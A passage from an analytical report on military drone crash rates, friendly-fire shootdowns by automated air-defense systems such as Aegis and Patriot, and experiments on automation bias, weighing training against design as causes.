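The Post counted 418 major drone crashes across the services from September 2001 to the end of 2013. Of these, 194 were Class A, the most serious class, and the rest were in the next class down. The Air Force's fighters and attack planes had about as many major crashes as the drones in that period but flew far more hours. Nobody had died in a drone accident.

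The true number of crashes was probably higher. In June 2013, Army safety officials wrote that the Army's drones had crashed at ten times the rate of its crewed aircraft over the previous nine months, and that even this rate understated the problem because commanders were not reporting many of the mishaps.

Crashes of cheap drones seldom count as Class A. According to C4ISRNET (2018), the Shadow had 271 mishaps between 2011 and 2017, but only one, a collision with a C-130 cargo plane over Afghanistan, was Class A. The Shadow's rate for mishaps of all classes ranged from about 36 to 76 per 100,000 hours in the years for which C4ISRNET gives flight hours. Comparing only Class A rates would make the Shadow look far safer than the Reaper.

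### What investigators blamed

Anthony Tvaryanas, William Thompson and Stefan Constable published the best-known study of causes, *Human Factors in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations*, in 2006. They coded 221 mishaps from ten years of records across the services, using the four levels of the Pentagon's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. The first level is the unsafe act, such as pressing the wrong button or breaking a rule. The second is the conditions that made the act more likely, such as fatigue or a confusing display. The third is supervision, and the fourth is the organization's decisions, for example about training and money. A crash can have causes at every level as well as a mechanical fault, so the shares of crashes due to people, organization and equipment overlap.

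Human factors contributed to 133 of the mishaps, or 60 percent. Tvaryanas and colleagues tested which conditions predicted an unsafe act by the operators. In the Air Force, these were the technological environment, which includes displays and controls, and cognitive factors such as lapses of attention. In the Army, they were organizational processes, operators' attitudes and states of mind, and poor teamwork. In the Navy, they included organizational processes and supervision. Skill errors were more common in the Air Force, and rule violations were more common in the Army.

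This study provides some of the best evidence that organization contributes to drone accidents, and that its contribution differs between forces. But the services also flew different aircraft, so a difference between the Army and the Air Force may be due to their drones. The study also included only flights that ended in a mishap. It could therefore show that crashes involving operator error tended to involve poor organization too, but not that poor organization made a crash more likely. To show that, researchers would need to code a sample of safe flights in the same way.

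The causes also changed over time. FlightGlobal reported on a study by Robert Nullmeyer, Robert Herz and Robert Leonik of Predator crashes that did more than $1 million in damage. Investigators blamed mechanical faults for 12 of the 15 crashes from 1997 to 2003, but human factors for 12 of the 15 from 2004 to 2006. The number of crashes blamed on human factors rose from at most three in seven years to 12 in three, so a drop in mechanical faults cannot alone explain their larger share. The rate of such crashes would have stayed the same only if annual flight hours had grown about ninefold.

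Blaming a crash on "human error" can also hide a design fault. The Post found at least five cases in which Predator pilots failed to turn on the system that keeps the aircraft stable, or turned it off by accident. One crew took off from Balad in Iraq in 2010 without noticing the red warning lights on their screens, and investigators blamed "pilot inattention". When several crews make the same mistake, the controls are probably part of the cause, as Ding would predict. A lock that prevented takeoff with the system off would have protected pilots regardless of how careful they were.

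Other accidents had little to do with pilots. After a Reaper crashed in California in 2009, investigators found that a valve in its oil system came from a company that did not design its products for aircraft, and that parts of such valves had been fitted upside down. In December 2024 another Reaper fell into the Mediterranean after its propeller came loose from the engine. The manufacturer, General Atomics, thought a retaining ring had probably failed. That kind of ring had a history of wear, but this one was only about halfway to its scheduled replacement. Better purchasing or maintenance, rather than more pilot training, might have prevented both crashes.

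The Predator crashed often partly because its builders chose to give it few backup systems. It had one engine, one alternator and one propeller, since they expected the enemy to shoot many of the aircraft down. Each Predator cost a little under $4 million, and 40 percent of the 269 that the Air Force bought had Class A accidents. Backups that prevented all of these accidents would have saved money only if they cost less than about $1.6 million per aircraft. This estimate leaves out lost missions and the danger to people on the ground, but it shows why a competent force might accept many crashes.

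### Pilot shortages and incomplete training

Congress's auditors measured the drone force's training and staffing for years, so its capacity can be compared with later accidents. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015) found that, on average, only 35 percent of pilots in seven Air Force units at one Nevada base completed the training for all their required missions in fiscal 2014. Pilots said their units were too short-staffed to train. The school meant to supply more pilots had 63 percent of its planned staff. The Air Force warned in its own guidance that having too few crews would "cause flight safety to suffer", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO: RPA Operations Undermanned, Overstressed*.

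The causes of the shortage were partly operational. The Air Force's requirement for drone pilots had more than quadrupled since 2008, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2017), and by March 2016 pilots on temporary loan from crewed aircraft filled 37 percent of the posts. C4ISRNET (2020) reported that the shortage of sensor operators grew from 10 percent in 2016 to 28 percent in 2019. The school had based the number of instructors it needed on a 49-day course that had since grown to 83 days. According to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), it could not fill even that number of posts, so it temporarily shortened the training.

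Accident rates fell as staffing shortages grew and rose after they ended, the opposite of what should have happened if staffing strongly affected safety. The rate was lower in each year from 2017 to 2019 than in 2016, even as the gap in sensor operators widened. The Air Force has had more than enough drone pilots since 2022, and by May 2024 it had filled 115 percent of the authorized posts. Yet 2023 had the highest accident rate in seven years.

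This counts against a simple link between staffing and safety, but there may still be a smaller effect. The Predator's retirement may have hidden harm from the shortages, and the high rate in 2023 may have been bad luck. Full staffing is also a poor measure of skill, and the Air Force achieved it partly by reducing its requirements.

The Army's figures are just as ambiguous. An Army review showed that most pilots in certain units did not complete fundamental training tasks in fiscal 2014, and Shadow mishaps reached about 76 per 100,000 flight hours that year. In fiscal 2015, 61 of the Army's 73 drone units flew less than half their minimum training goal of 340 hours, but the Shadow's mishap rate fell to about 36. Most of the 2014 accidents happened in Afghanistan, so a change in where the aircraft flew may have mattered more than training.

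Army officials told GAO that poor training had contributed to mishaps. They were in a position to know, but a stronger test would compare the 61 units with the 12 that trained more, using the same aircraft in similar conditions. The Army would also need a better measure of skill than its drone school's 98 percent graduation rate, which it cited to GAO in defense of how it selected operators. Officials had told GAO that senior leaders pressed the school to get students through.

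The effects of training and haste can be hard to separate in an accident. In September 2023, for example, a Reaper's spinning propeller killed Stephanie Rodriguez-Cosme, a contractor taking readings during a ground test. Air Force investigators found that she had learned the procedure incorrectly and was not paying close attention, and that her team was rushing because of earlier delays.

### Landing by hand and landing automatically

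The Air Force and the Army took very different approaches to landing drones. Air Force pilots in Nevada flew missions over Afghanistan by satellite, but the signal delay made landing that way difficult, so a second crew at the airfield took over and landed the aircraft by hand. The Air Force's pilots were officers, and for a long time they came from crewed aircraft. The Army used enlisted specialists who did not need cockpit experience, and it let software land its Shadow drones.

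In the Army's system, a radar beside the runway tracks a transponder on the drone. A computer compares the drone's position with the correct descent path and sends commands for speed, pitch and roll. If a gust pushes the drone too far off the path, the computer sends it around for another attempt. A vice president at AAI, which made the Shadow's control station, told GCN (2009) that the system had completed more than 100,000 missions and had caused very few landing incidents.

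John Young, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, criticized the Air Force in 2009 for leaving automatic landing out of its budget after losing a third of its Predators. His comments appeared in several versions, and his staff issued corrections, according to The Register's *USAF slammed for pranging Predators on manual* (2009). Pentagon figures from that March are more reliable. The Air Force had lost 65 of 195 Predators in Class A mishaps and attributed 36 percent of those losses to human error. Only 15 percent of the accidents happened during landing, so flawless automatic landing would have saved about 10 of the 65 aircraft. Frank Pace of General Atomics later blamed most Predator accidents on pilots' landing mistakes, but his company had built the aircraft and had a reason to blame the pilots.

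Young's comparison was also premature. The Army's closest equivalent to the Predator was the Sky Warrior, whose automatic takeoff and landing system the Army still considered immature, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missed Opportunity or Just OBE?*. The Army's experience came mostly from the Shadow, which was much smaller and landed into arresting gear. Some Shadow mishaps were failures to catch the net, so automation had not eliminated the Army's landing accidents either.

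After the Sky Warrior entered service as the Gray Eagle, its record was worse than the Predator's. It had 35 Class A mishaps from 2011 to 2017. C4ISRNET does not give flight hours for 2013 to 2015, but if the Gray Eagle never flew more in a year than the 77,389 hours it flew in 2017, it averaged at least 7 Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours. The Predator, which pilots landed by hand, averaged 4.79 from 2009 to 2013. The Gray Eagle's rate for mishaps of all classes rose from fewer than 4 per 100,000 hours in 2011 to nearly 20 in 2016.

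Automatic landing was probably not to blame. At least 11 of the 35 mishaps appear to have come from engine trouble, seven involved lost links, and three aircraft hit mountains. The Gray Eagle had a diesel engine, unlike the Predator. The Army was expanding its use of the aircraft while its drone units were short of training, and it waived entry requirements for about 40 percent of the pilots on its instructor course from fiscal 2013 to early 2015. Any of these factors could have outweighed the benefit of safer landings.

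Automatic landing thus replaced one difficult skill, but crews still had to respond to failing engines, plan routes around mountains and watch their fuel. The Air Force has since adopted automatic landing on the Reaper too. This allows a fairer test, because researchers could compare landing accidents per 1,000 landings before and after the change, with the same type of aircraft and similar crews.

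### From safe flight to safe weapons

If a Reaper's crew kills the wrong people and lands the aircraft safely, the flight adds hours but no mishap, so the Reaper's mishap rate falls slightly. The causes of crashes, such as engine failure, also overlap little with the causes of the mistaken strikes in Belgrade and Minab, such as outdated target data.

Lost communications are the most relevant part of the record for autonomous weapons. The Post found that crews had lost the link, or had it interrupted, in more than a quarter of the worst crashes. A drone without a link has to follow preprogrammed instructions, so it flies autonomously for a time. In September 2009 an armed Reaper failed to follow those instructions after its crew lost control of it over Afghanistan, and American fighters shot it down near the border with Tajikistan. Any autonomous weapon that its operators are supposed to be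 able to recall also needs a dependable response to lost contact.

The long decline in crash rates also depended on feedback that may be missing when a force chooses targets. When a Predator crashed, there was usually wreckage, a loss of several million dollars, and a board of officers ordered to find the cause. The attacker's records may show no sign that a strike was a mistake unless someone later investigates who died.

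## Accident investigations of automated military systems

Some mistaken attacks leave the attacker with wreckage to examine, because the victims are friendly forces or passengers on a scheduled airliner. Investigators have studied three sets of shootdowns by American air-defense crews, and one collision of an American destroyer, in unusual detail. The air-defense systems can select and fire at targets on their own if the crew turns on that mode. However, only one of the shootdowns clearly involved a missile that launched because of an automatic setting rather than a person's decision to fire.

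### USS Vincennes, 1988

The cruiser Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that connects a ship's radars to its missiles. Aegis tracked aircraft, helped classify them and paired each target with a weapon. It could also fire by itself, but on July 3, 1988, the captain made the decision. His ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. He decided to fire on the airliner about four minutes after it appeared on the ship's radar.

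The first mistake occurred when an operator attributed a military signal from a plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas to the airliner, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. The signal was an identification friend or foe (IFF) reply, which an aircraft's transponder sends in response to a coded radio query. Aegis also detected the airliner's civilian signal, but the officer coordinating air defense knew that Iranian military aircraft could send both kinds. A sailor looked for the flight in a published schedule and missed it, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the two airports were in different time zones. Crew members then reported that the aircraft was descending toward them, although Aegis data showed it climbing. The ship's two missiles killed all 290 people aboard the airliner.

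The Pentagon's first public account of the downing of Iran Air Flight 655 repeated the Aegis crew's errors. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the plane had been diving, outside its air corridor, at more than 500 miles per hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation found the plane had been climbing, inside the corridor, and flying more slowly. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had supplied accurate data and that people under stress had misread it. The Pentagon disciplined nobody, and the memo approving Fogarty's report, included in *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), contained an instruction for Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure. But Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised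 to modify the Aegis displays and to test operators psychologically, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

In *Machine Failing*, Ding gives the display a larger part in the accident. The screen did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitude readings from different moments in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which developed Aegis, had pushed in the 1970s for an indicator showing the change in altitude, and told Ding that he ended up screaming at his boss about it. His managers sensibly objected that the screen had little room, that more information might overwhelm operators, and that the radar beam was tall enough to distort the calculation. Jaffe also said the Navy discussed the software requirements with RCA in a single meeting of a few hours.

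Two other explanations for the false report of a descent also involve the display. Kristen Ann Dotterway, a naval officer, reconstructed the event and found that Aegis may have changed the airliner's track number, the label it gives each radar contact, without alerting the crew. The old number then belonged to an American plane that was landing on a carrier, so anyone who asked about that number would have heard that the aircraft was descending. Alternatively, someone may have mistaken the airliner's range, which was falling as it approached, for its altitude.

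The display could explain why several people thought the plane was descending, but they first took it for a fighter because of the misattributed signal. Inexperience may also have contributed. A fellow officer told Newsweek that the officer directing the ship's weapons was uncomfortable with computers and stuck notes on his screen.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The Army's Patriot batteries fire at aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies and ranks threats, and an operator must authorize each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are far more aircraft to confuse with missiles. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, official guidance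 was not to use the automatic mode. That guidance changed after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War and the Army came to trust it.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, though they could also defend themselves against missiles that home in on radars. On March 23, a battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an anti-radar missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery, but nobody was hurt.

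After the loss of the Tornado, commanders put launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before a battery fired. Like the bomber at Thule, this precaution created a new way for an accident to happen, because the batteries themselves stayed in automatic mode. About a week after the F-16 incident, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, but the first available launcher fired automatically. The Patriot missile's seeker found a Navy F/A-18, and the hit killed the pilot.

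Ding counts these three events as a quarter of Patriot's 12 engagements in the war. But in the F-16 incident, the aircraft attacked a Patriot. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles and fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents. Hawley's count of 2 in 11, or 18 percent, is therefore better.

Even that figure understates the system's accuracy. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down a friendly aircraft about once per 20,000 sorties. The two mistakes were a large share of the targets only because Iraq fired so few missiles. If it had fired 900 and the error rate per sortie had been the same, friendly aircraft would have been about 0.2 percent of the targets. Automatic operation would have suited a war with that many missiles better than the one the Army was fighting.

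The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems had performed very poorly, as they had in many exercises. Air-defense systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's software, displays and operating rules suited heavy missile attacks, and crews had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control. An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not stopped the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

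After the shootdowns, Hawley led the Army's research into how to keep Patriot operators vigilant. A general had described the operators' job to his laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley found that after 1991 the Army had used less experienced crews and trained them less. Instructors concentrated on rote drills that earned operators a certificate, so crews had little practice with ambiguous cases. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is effectively fully automated, even if someone is sitting at the controls.

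The Army later added similar incidents to its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen the training much, and routine transfers still moved people to other jobs before they became experts. Hawley reported in 2017 that crews testing new Patriot software kept making the same kinds of mistakes when events did not go as scripted.

Other analysts doubt that better crews would have saved the Tornado. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* judges that automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the shootdown, though other systems, had they worked, might have prevented it. The crew had about a minute to decide. Ding likewise thinks more experience would have made little difference, given how little time and information the crew had.

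The office that tested Patriot had already discovered that the system could mistake an aircraft for a radar-homing missile, but the Army failed to act on the finding. It neither corrected the fault nor included it in operators' training. A crew that knew of this error might have doubted the classification within a minute, although holding fire would have endangered them if the threat was real.

### Army and Navy doctrine compared

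Patriot and Aegis have similar automation, but the two services that operate them taught their crews to use it in opposite ways. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the two systems. Both can identify contacts manually or automatically. They can also recommend targets for a person to engage, or fire without human input while a person can still intervene.

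Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy assigned several sailors to identify each Aegis contact, even when the system could do so automatically, and warned them that the equipment might fail. CSET attributes the Patriot shootdowns partly to automation bias, or undue trust in the machine. It reports that in at least one shootdown, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the mistaken target. But the Aegis crew on the Vincennes overlooked correct information from the system. CSET concludes that both approaches carry risks.

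That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison cannot show which doctrine is safer. It covers only a few accidents, and CSET does not give the number of engagements or hours of operation for each system. The Navy training manual that CSET quotes dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes accident, so it is weak evidence of what the crew had learned.

The manual says that if a contact does not answer an IFF signal and time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor who distrusted the equipment could still follow this rule and shoot down a friendly aircraft whose transponder was broken.

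### USS John S. McCain, 2017

The destroyer John S. McCain had a computerized bridge system that let sailors steer and control the engines from touch screens at several stations. On August 21, 2017, the ship was in a collision while entering the Singapore Strait, one of the world's busiest waterways. About an hour earlier, the captain had switched the system to a backup mode, which he had grown used to partly because he could not understand some of the automated functions. The backup mode removed built-in safeguards. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* explains that one station could then take over the steering without another's agreement.

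The crew then moved engine control between stations. The sailors on watch wrongly believed they had lost steering and accidentally set the ship's two throttles to different speeds, according to the Washington Examiner's *’30 seconds’: Deadly USS McCain collision could have been avoided*. The destroyer turned sharply into the path of the tanker Alnic MC, and the ships collided within three minutes. Ten American sailors died. The steering had worked throughout, but the crew had effectively lost control of the ship because they did not know which station was steering it.

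The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the civilian agency that investigates US transport accidents, determined that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The written procedures for steering and engine control did not describe how to transfer control between stations. This omission is a rare example of a gap in doctrine that an inspector could have found before the accident. Singapore's investigators found that crew members had come from another warship with very different steering controls and that training may not have prepared them for the change, according to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*.

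The NTSB also found that the touch screens had made the crew's errors more likely. Ding bases his explanation on this finding. The bridge system's designers had not consulted the Navy's specialists in how people use equipment. Sailors regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. After the collision, the Navy surveyed its ships and found that crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. In 2019 it announced that it would add physical throttles.

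Fatigue and a heavy workload contributed as well, so all the main rival explanations have some support. The accident is also evidence against the high-reliability school's trust in experienced operators who bypass procedures, because the captain bypassed them by using the backup mode.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg was responsible for air defense of the carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group in the Red Sea. Its version of Aegis was among the most modern in service, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. Before any missile launch, Aegis automatically sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and will not fire at an aircraft that answers correctly, according to Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, so this protection depends on how well the IFF equipment works.

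On the night of December 21–22, the strike group attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. Link 16, the network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new team then took over in the ship's combat information center without knowing that the ship's IFF had malfunctioned. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and a radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

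The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. They mistook two of the Truman's F/A-18 fighters approaching the carrier for cruise missiles, and the captain decided to fire. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second missed the other jet by about 100 feet. Air Force Times reported that a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

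The Navy released its findings a year later. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites as causes a lack of joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning sailors did not speak up firmly enough to correct a mistake. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A shortage of refueling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser's officers had not helped plan the strike. As in the 1994 helicopter shootdown that Snook studied, units that had mostly worked apart suddenly depended on one another.

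Investigators blamed the captain most, but also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. The Navy removed the captain from command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the group from worn equipment and limited proficiency.

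TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes passages of the investigation that cite the deficient condition of both IFF and Link 16. The Aviationist reported that no mechanical failure contributed to the accident, but the quoted passages are better evidence. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem was a software fault that affected ships across the fleet. Since the accident, the Navy has spent more than $55 million to correct Aegis deficiencies and has begun 15 training initiatives.

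Other ships shared the fault, but of the more than 30 American surface ships that had taken part in these combat operations, only the Gettysburg is publicly known to have shot down an American aircraft. The faulty software was therefore not enough by itself to cause a shootdown, and the Gettysburg's lack of practice with the carrier is a plausible explanation for the difference. However, few of the other ships may have had to identify jets returning to a carrier during a missile attack. To separate the effects of training from those of circumstances, the Navy would need to compare near misses on ships that faced similar conditions after different amounts of joint practice.

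### Training against acquisition

Hawley's research provides evidence for both main explanations. He blames inadequate training and what he calls the "irreversible waterfall" of Pentagon acquisition. Ding, who interviewed Hawley and relies on him heavily, criticizes the same procedure. The two differ mainly over how much a better crew could achieve with a badly designed system. Hawley considers expert operators essential, but he is no longer sure what training would be adequate for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon.

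A change in training or a change in design might have prevented each accident. Most of the changes in the table are inferred from the investigations and were not formal recommendations.

| Accident | Change in training | Change in design |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Practice in checking altitude during an attack | A display that shows whether an aircraft is climbing |
| Patriot and the Tornado | Drills with aircraft that resemble radar-homing missiles | Reliable IFF or better classification software |
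| Patriot and the F/A-18 | Practice with launchers on standby in automatic mode | A separate command to permit firing |
| John S. McCain | Practice in moving control between stations | Physical throttles and a clear sign of which station is steering |
| Gettysburg | The full ten-day joint exercise | An alarm when IFF fails |

Both kinds of change are plausible in every row, so the accidents cannot show which explanation is generally right. None clearly meets Ding's standard of a known flaw that added no complexity and that training could not have fixed. Patriot's IFF comes closest, but the Defense Science Board was puzzled that a problem seen in so many exercises had never attracted enough support for a lasting solution. The military had plenty of user feedback but did not act on it, so involving users earlier might have changed little. The board also said the weakness in identifying aircraft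 extended beyond Patriot.

Ding's contrasting case is the 2021 Kabul airlift, which used scheduling software from an Air Force unit called Kessel Run. The operation involved 2,627 flights and carried more than 120,000 people in 17 days. The software could not handle that many flights and began to have trouble loading. Within 12 hours the developers had made several fixes, after trying them in a test environment and talking to users. The program that Kessel Run replaced had begun in 2006 and still had little contact with its users a decade later.

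The case shows that close contact with users can speed up repairs. It is weaker evidence about preventing accidents, as Ding partly acknowledges, because it covers a single mission. The worst likely result of a scheduling error was that a plane would take off without a tanker to refuel it and have to land in a country that would not accept its passengers. The software also failed under load, and no similar airlift had been planned with the older kind of software for comparison. Ding warns that continuous updates may not suit systems such as nuclear command and control.

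### Shootdowns in the 2026 Iran war

*U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15E jets in March 2026, early in the war with Iran. On December 4, an American F-16 crashed near the coast of Oman after Iranian drone and missile threats in the area. Central Command's preliminary assessment is that the pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. An unnamed official told Toropin that American forces had fired on the jet, but *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether anything hit it directly. The pilot is in good condition, and the investigation continues.

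Neither journalist reports evidence that automation contributed to the loss of the F-15Es or the F-16. A person can misidentify an aircraft with any equipment, so both events should be counted as friendly-fire incidents but not yet as accidents with automated weapons.

On December 6 the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" for incidents in which friendly units engage American or allied forces. The new term is less precise in ordinary use because it could also describe a strike on a school. It also implies that someone chose the wrong target, before investigators have established the cause. Anyone counting these incidents over several years will need to search for both terms and check that the Pentagon's definition has not changed.

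### How investigations can mislead

Boards of inquiry study accidents, such as a ship shooting down a friendly jet, but not the many operations in which similar crews avoided them. If 80 of 100 crews were poorly trained and training had no effect on accidents, about 80 percent of accidents would still involve poorly trained crews, and most boards would correctly report poor training. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with its group, but this is evidence of a cause only if ships that avoided such accidents had usually spent more time with theirs.

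Boards also tend to focus on crews. Their members are typically military operators who want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials, according to *Machine Failing*, which cites an interview with C.W. Johnson, who wrote a handbook on military accidents. By Ding's count, the 153-page report on the Vincennes mentions the captain, Will Rogers, more than 70 times and the operators' experience nearly 20 times, but never mentions RCA, the developer. Part of this imbalance is natural, because a board that asks why a ship fired has to discuss its captain. Nor do the mentions necessarily imply blame, since the investigation cleared Rogers. But a board that never considers the developer cannot discover whether better contact between engineers and sailors would have prevented the accident.

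The McCain collision shows that the explanation of an accident can depend on who investigates it. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* lists the design of the bridge system among failures by "leadership and watchstanders", although the people on the bridge had not designed it. The NTSB, which is independent of the Navy, criticized the design directly but still put the Navy's poor oversight first. This conclusion is good evidence for the capacity explanation because the NTSB had less reason than the Navy to protect the service or the contractor.

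Hindsight is another problem, since investigators know which of many warnings turned out to matter. Evidence from before an accident avoids this problem. Congress's auditors examined the testing of Aegis between September 1987 and March 1988, and published their report three weeks after the Vincennes shot down the airliner. They found that crews could work out roughly when and from where the simulated threats would come. In 1992 Hawley warned in a paper of the dangers of relying on Patriot's automatic mode. After the 2003 shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that his paper had predicted everything that happened.

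Hawley writes that specialists in his field can predict very well what kinds of errors a system's users will make, but are very weak at predicting how many or when. The Army could therefore have learned from his 1992 paper what to train for, but not how many aircraft it would lose or whether a better-prepared force would have lost fewer. It could get some of the missing numbers from operational tests if it recorded how often crews with different amounts of experience fired at the wrong target when a test departed from its script.

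## Experiments on training and trust in automated advice

Experiments can measure how often people make mistakes with automated advice, because researchers give many people the same task and decide in advance when the machine will be wrong. Most of these experiments study automation bias, which is too much trust in a machine, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right.

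### Measuring bias and aversion

In a typical experiment, a participant classifies something, such as an aircraft that may be friendly or hostile. A person or an AI program then gives advice, and the participant may keep the first answer or change it. The researchers decide at random whether the advice is right. Switching from a right answer to a wrong one on a machine's advice counts as automation bias. Keeping a wrong answer when the machine gives the right one counts as algorithm aversion.

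Suppose an AI contradicts each of two groups 200 times and is wrong in half of those cases:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched after wrong advice (automation bias) | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Kept a wrong answer despite right advice (algorithm aversion) | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| All switches | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Correct final answers | 140 of 200 | 100 of 200 |

Both groups switch equally often, but group A gets far more answers right. Group B has more automation bias and more algorithm aversion, so reducing one does not necessarily increase the other. If a study reports only how often people switch, readers cannot distinguish the two groups.

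### Knowledge of AI and reliance on it

Michael Horowitz, who developed adoption-capacity theory, and Lauren Kahn, a co-author of the CSET comparison of Patriot and Aegis, ran a large experiment of this kind. Their 2023 paper, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, reports results from about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. They then usually received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing and training.

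Participants changed 23 percent of their answers when they had the chance. Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised switching by less than 2 percentage points. Skill made more difference. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right.

The main finding is that the predicted rate of switching after AI advice rose and then fell with background in AI, an index of people's knowledge, familiarity and experience. The rate was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent in the middle of the scale, and 16 percent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. If they are right, a short introductory course on AI could make operators trust a machine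 too much.

The evidence for the fall at the highest scores is thin. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, and about three-quarters scored below 0.32 on an index that runs from 0 to 1. The 16 percent figure also appears to be an extrapolation, because the published coefficients give that figure for a score of 1, and nobody scored above 0.9. For the highest actual scores, the coefficients predict about 19 percent, almost the same as for people with no background.

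The theory nevertheless describes people with no background in AI as averse to it and those with the most as relying on it appropriately. Only the accuracy of their switches could justify that distinction. A supplementary analysis offers some support, because among people who had done badly in practice, accuracy in using the algorithm's advice rose with background in AI, from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent. But the researchers did not assign anyone's background, and people who know a lot about AI may also pay more attention to a computer task.

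### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey in 2022 who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of the rounds with AI advice, and the public in 9.0 percent. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and this error was impossible. In rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

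A gap of that size would matter in practice. If a system misidentified 200 of 10,000 aircraft, operators would accept about 36 of those errors if they followed wrong advice as often as the public did, and about 17 if they followed it as often as the cadets did. For operators who behaved like the public, halving the number of machine errors would help about as much, reducing the errors they accept to 18.

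Kahn and colleagues also report almost the same rate of algorithm aversion in both groups, 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. These figures are probably not a valid measure of aversion. Cadets had AI advice in 516 easy rounds, and 229 of these were counted as aversion. If the advice was correct in about half of the 516 rounds, those 229 cases would be 89 percent of the rounds with correct advice. Cadets were usually right in practice, so in many of these cases the AI's advice probably matched the cadet's answer, leaving nothing to change. The study therefore does not show whether cadets were as likely as the public to reject a useful correction.

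### Whether training explains the difference

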